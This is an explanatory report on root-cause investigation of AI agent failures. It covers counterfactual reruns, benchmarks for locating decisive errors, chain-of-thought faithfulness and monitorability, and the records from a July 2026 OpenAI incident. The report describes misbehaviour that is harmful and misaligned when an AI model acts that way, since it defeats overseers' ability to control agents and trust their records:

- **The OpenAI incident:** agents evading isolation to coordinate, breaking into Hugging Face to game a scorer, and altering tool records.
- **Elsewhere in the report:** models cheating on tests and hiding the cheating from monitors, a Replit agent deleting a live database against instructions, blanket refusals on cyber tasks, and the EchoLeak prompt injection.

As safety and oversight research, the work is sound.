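| System | The scaffold removed the ledger's date before passing on the rows | The tool's raw reply, compared with the text the model received |
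| Contextual | The lookup tool returned an old copy | The tool's state at step 17, and the live ledger at the same moment |
| Contextual | The customer's request looked like a new claim | The customer's messages in both runs |
| Cognitive | The model treated an undated ledger as current | The model's outputs after step 17, any chain of thought, and repeat runs |

The company can collect most of this evidence itself, but only the model's developer has the training records, and even those may not show the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had all the records, yet it could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together.

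### Finding the decisive step

The engineer begins by rebuilding the run, which means putting the transcript, the tools' own logs and the database history in order and checking that they agree. The next task is to find the step where the run went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Write Z = 1 for a run that fails and Z = 0 for one that succeeds. A mistake at step t is decisive if

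Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

If several mistakes meet this test, they choose the earliest.

The cause of a failure often lies in an earlier step than the one that does the damage. Shah (2026) argues in *Causal Agent Replay* that when an agent wrongly issues a refund, the step where it pays is usually not the step where it decided to pay. Stopping the agent at step 23 would have prevented the second refund, but so would checking the bank's records at an earlier step, and that earlier step is the one that meets the definition.

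The definition is weak here because it considers only what agents do. Looking up the ledger at step 17 was sensible, but the lookup tool returned the wrong result. An investigator who applied the definition strictly would blame the agent for not double-checking and never mention the tool. To find the root cause, the engineer should also ask what would have happened if each tool had returned the right result.

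### Why one rerun proves little

One test is to rerun the agent with a correct ledger and see whether it still pays. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different actions. If the agent doesn't pay this time, the reason may be the correct ledger or chance.

Luck of this kind is common. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) simulated the back office of an online shop, where agents handled late-delivery refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. They collected 62 runs that the agents had consistently failed. When they restored these runs to a random step, repeated the agent's original action and let the agent continue, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded without any correction.

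Some methods for finding causes do not account for this. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as a cause if at least one of several proposed replacements turns the failure into a success. If an agent had a 27.7% chance of succeeding anyway, three replacements that made no difference would still yield at least one success about 62% of the time (1 − 0.723³), and the method would wrongly count the step as a cause.

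Canale and Soulis remove the luck by comparing two sets of reruns from the same step:

causal repair = success rate after the correction − success rate after repeating the original action

Each rate comes from five reruns. The second set is a control that shows how often the agent recovers without intervention.

Starting each rerun just before the suspect step also helps. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that rerunning a whole task is costly, and that the result is hard to interpret because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change under test.

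### Rerunning the refund

The engineer at the refund company restores the run to the moment before step 17 and reruns it from there 100 times. In 50 reruns the lookup tool returns the outdated ledger, and in the other 50 it returns the correct one. All payments go to a test account, and a simple program stands in for the supervisor and approves every request. The results below are invented.

| Ledger | Reruns | Paid a second time | Share |
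|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | 50 | 44 | 0.88 |
| Correct | 50 | 1 | 0.02 |

The difference is 0.88 − 0.02 = 0.86. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 50 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 50) ≈ 0.10

so the true difference probably lies between 0.76 and 0.96. The formula is rough when one of the counts is as low as 1. A more careful method (Newcombe's) gives about 0.71 to 0.93, which leads to the same conclusion.

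The outdated ledger therefore caused nearly all of the second payments in this setup. The engineer changed nothing else, so an unclear request or a model that acts too quickly cannot explain the difference, although either may have made the agent more likely to pay twice when the ledger was outdated. The company has a strong reason to repair the lookup tool.

In six reruns the agent had the outdated ledger but did not make a second payment. If it checked the bank's records in all six, the company could make that check compulsory. In one rerun the agent made a second payment even with a correct ledger, which suggests a separate fault. With only 50 reruns, the true rate of that fault could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 10%, so repairing the tool might still leave some customers with two refunds.

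The experiment does not show why the model accepted an undated ledger. Perhaps its training examples contained only current data, or human raters preferred agents that finished quickly. Every rerun used the same model, so the results fit both explanations equally well. The company could try another developer's model, but the two models would differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of one part of the training. The original developer could train two versions that differ in a single respect and test both on the refund case, but this would be expensive.

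A successful repair also doesn't prove what caused the failure. Suppose the engineer adds an instruction to distrust undated ledgers, and the second payments stop. The instruction is worth keeping, but its absence may not have been the original cause. Canale and Soulis make the same distinction about their own scores, which give credit for a correction that works whether or not it addresses the earliest cause.

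The reruns also cannot show what the supervisor would have done with a better screen, because the stand-in approved everything. The company would need to test different screens with real people to find that out.

### What a rerun has to restore

A fair rerun must use the same model version, because an update may have changed how the model treats missing dates. If the developer has withdrawn the old version, the engineer can test only its successor. The rerun must also use the full context from the original run, including the system prompt and earlier messages, and the same settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the outputs are.

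Tool results and the state of the surrounding systems need the same care. If the engineer corrects the ledger rows in the transcript but leaves the old copy in the lookup tool, an agent that checks again will get the old rows. Changing only what the agent has read is therefore a different test from changing the database as well.

The state an agent inherits from earlier work can greatly affect whether it succeeds. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites the ChainSWE benchmark, in which coding agents fix a series of bugs. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when researchers reset the code to a correct state before each one, and 36.5% when the agents had to continue from the code left by earlier work.

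Pakhomov and Nijkamp, of Salesforce, also tested whether restoring a saved state recreates the original run. They used a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, and replaced the model with a fixed script so that it could not add variation. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times. When the five copies used the same random seed, they always agreed with each other. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

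The saved files had left out the software's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 states matched. An engineer who only compared the copies with each other would have missed the fault. So would one who only checked outcomes, because the script reached the same final result in every case. Nobody yet knows how much such differences affect an agent run by a real model.

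Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history to test that claim with a rerun, or with a method that reruns have validated. They also want researchers to report how closely an unchanged rerun matches the original. Exact replay may be impossible when a company uses a model over the internet, because the model's developer controls the hardware and software. In that case the company can compare rates over many reruns, as in the refund experiment, and include some unchanged reruns.

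### How well people and models find errors in traces

Reruns take time and money, so engineers usually start by reading the trace or asking a model to read it. Both methods are less reliable than they may seem.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures by teams of cooperating AI agents. Three experts read the logs and marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. This took them a total of about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers and settled those cases by discussion. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model agrees with the experts, including on cases they were initially unsure about.

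The researchers then asked models to find the same errors by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. The best method for naming the agent responsible was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step only 14.2%. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer and was close to zero for runs of 93 to 130 steps. Finding the approximate step was easier. On logs from a hand-designed team of agents, reading the whole log at once came within five steps of the error 43.1% of the time, which would at least tell an engineer where to start.

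*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task, because a trace could contain many errors and models had to find each one and name its type. Four annotators with software experience marked 841 errors in 148 traces from research and coding agents, taking 30 to 40 minutes per trace. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the type right for 18% of errors in the research traces and 5% in the coding traces. The coding traces were too long for three of the eight models to process.

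Scores have risen since. *FALAT* (2026) describes a method that follows how later steps depend on earlier ones, and reports results on the Who&When failures:

| Method | Correct step, automatically designed teams | Correct step, hand-designed team |
|---|---|---|
| Best result with GPT-4o (Zhang and colleagues) | 25.5% | 12.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone (*FALAT*) | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| *FALAT*'s best configuration | 46.0% | 29.1% |

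Claude Sonnet 4 is well behind the models of late 2026, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

Better scores may also come from shortcuts. Canale and Soulis cite research showing that on existing benchmarks, always picking the last step as the cause is right 67% to 96% of the time. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) proposes subtracting from a method's score the score of the best rule based only on a step's position, so that the method gets credit only for what it gains by reading the run.

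Another approach is to create failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run failed. This removes much of the doubt about what caused each failure, but an inserted error can look out of place. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that simple predictors that never compared one step with another could match or beat GPT-4.1 on such benchmarks.

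ReplayRCA does not use labels. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action, and the benchmark scores that action by whether the original agent then succeeds. Canale and Soulis tested 13 recent models on their set of 62 failed runs. Grok 4.7 did best, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too small to establish a ranking. Five of the failed runs could not be repaired by any model.

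In one of the runs, an agent issued a series of late-delivery refunds and then sent the customer an incomplete email. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43. With each rewrite, the agent succeeded in four or five of five reruns, compared with one of five with its original email. Another model wrongly placed the error one step earlier and changed the amount of a refund at step 42. The agent failed all five reruns with that change, although it had succeeded in three of five with its original refund.

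The same model may also give different answers when asked twice. In a repeat test, GPT-6 Luna chose the same step on 74% of the failures. A model that explains failures well also won't necessarily be good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol improved the success rate by 45.2 points when it knew that a run had failed and could read all of it, but by only 30.6 points when it had to step in during the run without knowing the outcome.

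These failures came from small models in a simulated shop where every state could be restored exactly. A real company has messier records and cannot return its customers to an earlier state. For the refund company, a model's diagnosis would be an easy way to choose which reruns to try first, but it would be poor evidence on its own for disciplining the supervisor.

### Using logs to check the tests

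Companies also use test scores to decide whether an agent is ready to handle refunds, and a score can be wrong for reasons that are visible only in the logs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators should examine what agents did as well as whether they passed. They collected cases in which coding agents looked more capable than they were because they found the answer in a project's later history, and cases in which missing tools made agents look too weak. An agent can also do something dangerous while passing a test.

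Their main example is τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents deal with simulated airline customers. The researchers looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They gave the logs to two AI judges and then checked each task by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 had faults: nine contradicted the airline policy the agent had to follow, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

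Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models. Removing tasks that agents nearly always fail would raise the average even if those tasks were sound, so the result depends on the accuracy of the hand checks. Another research group had already found many of the same faults, which supports those checks.

The logs also revealed differences between agents with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well on the sound tasks, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy roughly four times as often, for example by granting an undeserved refund.

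Kirgis and colleagues argue that writing better tests is not enough, because nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. Half the tasks in τ-Bench were still faulty despite its age and popularity, which supports their argument. AI judges make mistakes and are expensive to run on long logs. The researchers acknowledge the mistakes and recommend checking the judges' labels against human ones. They also warn against claiming, without an experiment, that a behaviour caused a failure. The same limit applies to reading a single trace.

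The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found an equally serious problem in its own results. It reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks. Staff read a sample of the transcripts, measured their length and make-up, searched for key phrases, and used another model to look for particular kinds of statement.

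About 30% of one model's transcripts were unusually long, around 800 messages. In these, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually entered the refusal into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The pass rate counted all of these attempts as failures, so the model looked less able even though it had often not tried.

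The review was fairly cheap. Searching 90 transcripts of failed attempts for one kind of statement cost about £30, so searching all 6,390 would cost roughly £2,100 at that rate. But the Institute could not say how many more tasks the model would have solved without the refusals, and it listed such "what if" questions as future work. Answering them would require rerunning the model with different instructions or a different scaffold.

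### What outsiders can learn without the traces

Most people who study agent failures never see companies' internal transcripts, so they have to rely on news reports, court papers, security notices and companies' own statements. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 cases drawn from such sources, disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation, and a second person checked each one.

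The registry is useful for learning what can go wrong. In 184 cases someone suffered real consequences, while most of the others were weaknesses that researchers had demonstrated or reported. In 92 cases the agent failed without an attacker, as when a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 despite instructions not to make changes. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a well-known security test, involve an attacker, so a company that relied on it would never test for a failure like the one on Replit or the double refund.

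The registry cannot show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many runs ended without a public report. Harm occurred in 87 of the 92 cases without an attacker, but that is mostly because near misses, such as an agent almost deleting a database, rarely become public.

Comparisons within the registry can mislead in the same way. Among 336 cases in which a generative AI system acted, harm occurred in 54% of the 59 with fully autonomous agents and 8% of the 25 with agents that needed approval for important actions. The gap may reflect the kinds of cases in each group rather than the effect of human approval. Attacks or failures in real use made up 33 of the fully autonomous cases but only 2 of those with approval. Nearly all the rest were researchers' demonstrations and reported weaknesses, which seldom harm anyone. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that autonomy explains the gap.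 They disclose as a conflict of interest that their employer sells security products for agents.

The public sources give the least information about causes. In 390 of the 487 cases, they do not include how the safeguards performed, and the registry lists the agent's access to tools as unknown in all 487. If the double refund became public, its entry would probably record that an agent had paid a customer twice, but not whether the ledger, the scaffold or the model needed repair.

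In 2025 researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the weakness, known as EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues tried to work out its causes from public information but could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The first problem calls for separating the user's instructions more clearly from outside text, while the second calls for changing how the model responds to commands it has identified as malicious. Without the logs and the details of the fix, outsiders cannot check whether Microsoft fixed the right problem.

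## What chain-of-thought records reveal and what they miss

A chain of thought might have helped outsiders work out why Copilot followed the hidden commands, for example if the model had written "this email contains instructions that look malicious" before obeying them. Ezell and colleagues say such text would help investigators, but that voluntary incident databases usually lack it because it can be sensitive. The text is also useful only if it reflects what drove the model's behaviour.

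### What the reasoning text adds

Suppose the refund agent had produced this text just before step 23:

> The customer wants this closed today. I could check the bank's payment list, but that needs another approval. The ledger has no date on it. It shows no earlier refund, so I'll pay.

The record of actions contains only the payment. The reasoning adds a goal (closing the case that day), an alternative the agent rejected (checking the bank's list) and a warning sign (the missing date). An engineer who read it would know which reruns to try first, such as one without the customer's deadline and one with a date added to the ledger.

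According to Kirgis and colleagues, intent often appears in an agent's reasoning before it appears in its actions, and sometimes it never leads to action. In one test of OpenAI's o3 model, the reasoning included the option of underperforming on purpose, but the model then answered honestly. A record of the answers alone would not show that this option had come up. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also found that reading a model's reasoning can expose misbehaviour far more effectively than reading only its actions and outputs.

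### The planted-hint experiments

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the real causes of the model's answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes their results and repeats the test on 12 models whose weights are public. The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
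2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor prefers it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

The score is then

faithfulness rate = switches where the reasoning mentions the hint / all switches

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so brevity alone doesn't explain the low scores. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where using the hint earned a reward. The models learned to use it, but their reasoning generally mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

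Models mentioned the hint more often in Young's study. In 41,832 runs on 498 questions, they switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference.

How often the models mentioned a hint depended heavily on its type. They mentioned it 79.4% of the time when it claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion and 35.5% when it was an answer the model had supposedly given before. A customer's insistence on a refund is more like the professor's opinion than the unauthorised answer key, so reasoning text may often leave out that kind of pressure.

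The scores also depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judging was more lenient and that the model may have changed. A second automatic method of judging the same 10,276 cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final answers, using a rougher keyword search. About 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A company that kept only its agent's final messages would lose most of this information.

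*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This seems right, since a short text can't list everything that affected an answer. But an investigator still needs to know about any influence the text omits, even if the reasoning is faithful.

### Other tests

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the strongest recent case for trusting models' explanations. They asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

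gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack. The same conclusion held when chains of thought replaced the explanations written for users.

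However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all the predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. That principle was plausible, but it didn't explain both of the model's choices, because GPT-5.2 chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

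Researchers can also test reasoning by removing part of it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes tests of 16 leading models on simple tasks, including school mathematics. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, removing one sentence of reasoning changed the answer less than 18% of the time. Some models trained specifically to reason depended more on each step. An investigator therefore can't assume that each written step led to the next. However, a low rate of changed answers doesn't prove that the text is false, because another sentence may repeat the removed point or the task may be easy enough to do without it.

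*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive, because explanations vary between runs, just as actions do. In the refund case, an engineer should check how often the remark about the missing date appears in repeat runs.

### Omission, rationalisation and error

A chain of thought can mislead an investigator by leaving out a cause or by giving a false one. It can also faithfully record a mistake. The refund might produce any of these:

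| Problem | What the reasoning says | What happened | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | "The request meets the policy, so I'll pay." | The customer's threat to complain tipped the decision | Rerun without the threat |
| Later rationalisation | "I compared the options, and the policy favours payment." | The model would have paid whatever the comparison showed | Change the comparison and see if the agent still pays |
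| Plain error | "The ledger is up to date and shows no earlier refund." | The ledger was old, and the model relied on it | Check the ledger's date, then rerun with a correct copy |

The plain error may be the most useful of these to an engineer because it points directly to the ledger. Faithful reasoning can contain false statements like this one. Reasoning can also be unfaithful even when everything it states is true. In the first row, for example, the request may really have met the policy.

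Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe two further possibilities. Generating the text may help the model compute its answer even though the words don't describe the computation, or the model may encode information in its choice of words. Researchers can look for such encoding by paraphrasing the reasoning and checking whether the model's performance drops. No single test detects every kind of unfaithfulness, so Davies and Bearman want developers to publish results from several.

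### How training can spoil the record

Developers train reasoning models partly by scoring their attempts at a task and making high-scoring behaviour more common. If the score depends on the chain of thought, training can improve the text without improving the behaviour.

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a model's chain of thought can reveal its plans to cheat. Ezell and colleagues recount one case, in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a coding test by skipping the checks on its work. Strongly penalising such reasoning can teach models to hide their cheating rather than stop it.

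Scoring only the final output is safer, but it can have a similar effect. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* gives two reasons. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, because the answer follows the reasoning, so training that rewards the answer reinforces the reasoning as well.

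Developers have also scored reasoning by accident. OpenAI has a policy against scoring it, but reported in 2026 that it had done so while training GPT-5.4 Thinking and several other released models. It found no clear sign that their reasoning had become less informative, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a reviewer from the safety research group Redwood Research thought that OpenAI's analysis removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised.

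*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic made a similar mistake in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It occurred in office work, computer use, and some science and mathematics tasks, and the first two are close to what a refund agent does. Redwood warns that misleading reasoning might lead investigators to conclude wrongly that a model's bad behaviour was unintentional. But it doubts that these accidents are the main reason Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's.

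The newest models may record less of their reasoning for other reasons. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better able to control what it writes there. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's finding that telling Astra about a monitor can make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Davies and Bearman note that Astra can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. A short chain of thought therefore doesn't show that the model did little work before it acted.

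### The appeal of clean reasoning

A company that expects lawsuits has its own reasons to prefer that a model's reasoning contain no awkward remarks. After data breaches, some lawyers told investigators to leave adjectives and recommendations out of their reports. A developer could similarly train a model by penalising any reasoning that mentions doubts, risks or possible rule violations. A business that only rents the model could instruct it to leave out such remarks, although the model might not comply.

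After training like this, the refund agent might write:

> The ledger shows no earlier refund. The request meets the policy, so I'll pay.

The agent still pays the customer twice. The company's lawyer would much rather show a jury this version, because it contains no sign that anything was wrong. But the engineer would no longer learn about the missing date, the deadline or the skipped bank check.

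OpenAI's and Anthropic's training errors were accidents, so they are not evidence that developers do this to limit their liability. A company could also spoil the record unintentionally by showing reasoning to customers and rewarding text that looks professional, which may train away the remarks that engineers most need.

### What customers actually receive

Most businesses use a model over the internet, so they can keep only what its provider sends them. As of late 2026, customers of Anthropic and OpenAI do not normally receive the raw chain of thought.

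According to Anthropic's technical documentation page *Thinking*, customers can receive either a summary of Claude's reasoning, written by a different model, or an empty field. The empty field is the default on recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Either way, customers also get an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they send back with later requests so that Claude can continue from it. If customers instead ask Claude to write out its reasoning in the answer, several recent models may refuse.

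AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning to customers, while the later Claude 4 models returned a summary.

OpenAI doesn't return the reasoning text either. It supplies items that a customer can't read but can pass back to the model, and encrypts them if the customer has chosen not to let OpenAI store the conversation. Customers can also ask for a summary, according to documentation quoted in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. But the developer who started the thread found that the "concise" setting, one of three, had begun to return nothing on three models in late March 2026. A business that used that setting and didn't check the results would have a gap in its records.

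The exception is a model that a business can run itself. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models give full access to the reasoning, as a developer noted in another forum discussion, *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*.

| Model | Raw reasoning | What a business can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models | Not returned | A summary, if it asks for one, and an encrypted copy it can't read |
| OpenAI's hosted models | Not returned | A summary, where available, and opaque or encrypted items |
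| Open-weight models such as gpt-oss | Available | The full text |

Outside safety evaluators sometimes get to see raw chains of thought. Davies and Bearman report that developers shared them with the evaluation group METR during a pilot assessment, and that Google DeepMind says it may share them for specific safety checks. Those arrangements wouldn't help the refund company investigate an ordinary payment.

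The company can still keep every instruction, tool call, tool result and visible message. It should also ask for summaries before anything goes wrong, and label them so nobody later mistakes them for the model's own text. A summary could easily leave out a brief remark about an undated ledger. If the company never requested summaries, its files may contain only the encrypted copy of the reasoning. McCanna, who inspected session logs from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, found a 600-character signature where he expected the reasoning. He advised readers to know this before promising anyone an audit trail.

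Encryption can also complicate reruns. For some accounts, Anthropic now rejects a request if the customer has changed the instructions, tools or messages that came before an earlier piece of reasoning. The rerun from just before step 17 should still work, because the engineer changes only what comes next. But if the engineer adds a warning about old ledgers to the system prompt and continues from step 22, the request will fail unless the engineer also removes the earlier reasoning. The rerun will then differ from the original in two ways.

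### A sentence of reasoning in court

Suppose the company did keep a summary, with a line stating that the agent "noted that the ledger had no date and proceeded with the refund". The supervisor's lawyer might present this as proof that the company's software knew about the problem and paid anyway, while the approval screen gave the supervisor no warning. In another case, a lawyer might use similar words to argue that an agent intended to break a rule.

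That argument depends on four claims: that the summary matches what the model wrote, that the missing date played some part in the decision, that a model's output can count as knowledge, and that this knowledge belongs to the company. Faithfulness tests can help only with the second. The last two are legal questions for a court, and the company would point out that none of its staff had read the sentence when the agent paid.

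The company's lawyer would probably also reply that the sentence is machine output from a single run and needs corroboration. This reply is strong because GPT-5.2 stated a clear principle for its choice in the car dilemma, then abandoned it when the researchers swapped the victims. A juror who read only the first answer could easily have mistaken that principle for the model's motive.

But the supervisor's lawyer may find corroboration. An expert could rerun the agent with a date on the ledger to test whether the missing date mattered. The transcript may also show that the agent opened the company's policy on old ledgers at step 20. That would prove the rule was in the model's input, regardless of what its reasoning contained.

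The lawyer could make a simpler argument if the remark had appeared before. Suppose 200 earlier summaries mentioned undated ledgers, and an engineer had read some of them in March. Those summaries would be evidence of what the engineer knew, whether or not the remarks explained the agent's earlier decisions. A company that reads its agents' reasoning can learn about faults sooner, but it may find it harder to deny later that it knew about them.

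The company may want to rely on the reasoning too. It might argue that the customer's deadline had no effect on the agent because the chain of thought never mentions it. The planted-hint experiments show why such silence can be weak evidence. Suppose an investigator starts with a 50% belief that the deadline affected the decision, and the model mentions such influences in a share m of the cases where they matter. If it never mentions an influence that had no effect, then after reading a chain of thought that says nothing about the deadline, the investigator should believe that

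P(deadline mattered | no mention) = (1 − m) / (2 − m)

The probability falls only from 50% to 43% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 25%, but to about 9% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's 89.9%. Both rates come from multiple-choice questions and may be quite wrong for refunds. The company could estimate its own agent's rate by adding deadlines to test cases and counting how often the reasoning mentions the ones that change the decision. If it receives only summaries, it should run the test on those, because a summary may leave out a deadline that the full reasoning mentioned.

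## What the records of the July 2026 OpenAI incident could and could not explain

The refund company might have only summaries of its agent's reasoning. In August 2026, after a much more serious failure, OpenAI gave three outside researchers the full reasoning from about 1,300 agent runs. The researchers worked out most of what the agents did and many of the reasons the agents gave. They could not establish why the models were inclined to behave that way, partly because of gaps in the records and partly because of limits on what they could examine.

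In July OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of these joined an attack that gained unauthorised access to the AI platform Hugging Face. Many of the agents had exercises they could not solve in the intended way, and they were looking for a way to trick the automatic scorer.

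### What the investigators received

Two of the researchers came from METR and the third from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI provided:

- about 1,300 transcripts, each with the raw chain of thought
- 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files
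- model credits for the analysis, of which they used about $400,000
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers

They took no payment. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data.

The agents' raw reasoning changed the likely explanation for the break-in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the exercises. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could simply have submitted their answers.

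A log of the break-in would have looked much the same with either motive, but the two motives call for different fixes. Protecting the answers better would have made little difference to agents that already had them, but removing the impossible exercises might have helped more. The evidence for this motive is stronger than one model's account of itself, because the agents' messages and the tasks they assigned to one another fit it too.

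### Gaps in the record

#### No times for individual actions

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time, but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had happened to see a clock, and estimated the rest:

estimated time = t₁ + (k / n) × (t₂ − t₁)

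Here t₁ and t₂ are two known times, n is the number of steps between them, and k is the number of steps from the first known time to the action. Suppose an agent saw that the time was 14:00 and, ten steps later, that it was 15:00. The formula puts the fifth step at 14:30. But if the second step was a program that ran for 50 minutes, the fifth step happened at about 14:54.

To test the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where close neighbours made the estimates easy. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, which matched the estimates to within a few minutes.

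The recorded times are accurate enough to show the day, and usually the hour, when agents joined the attack, but they are less useful for deciding which agent did something first. Three agents seem to have altered their tool records before the agent whose method others copied, but the investigators thought inaccurate times might explain this. They therefore can't be sure whether several agents found such methods independently.

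#### Missing stretches of activity

Agents worked in containers, which are isolated computing environments. When a container reset, the latest part of the transcript disappeared, along with the agent's memory of it. One agent later found messages it had written and wrote in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. Other transcripts ended before the run was over.

To measure the loss, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the actions that had produced them. They found the action for 93 messages. For six more they found only the probable agent, and they could not trace the last one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Because the sample was small, the true share of messages with a recorded action could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

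The ends of runs may matter more than their share of the total suggests. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspected that an outside process had stopped them. Because they stopped, nobody can say whether they would have managed to cheat the scorer or how much further into Hugging Face they would have gone. A missing stretch could also hide the fact that an agent had erased evidence, although the investigators thought this unlikely.

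#### Altered tool records

In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had made the record of a tool call differ from what had happened. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Their search missed at least one case they knew about, so the true number is probably higher. They also could not rule out subtler changes designed to escape notice.

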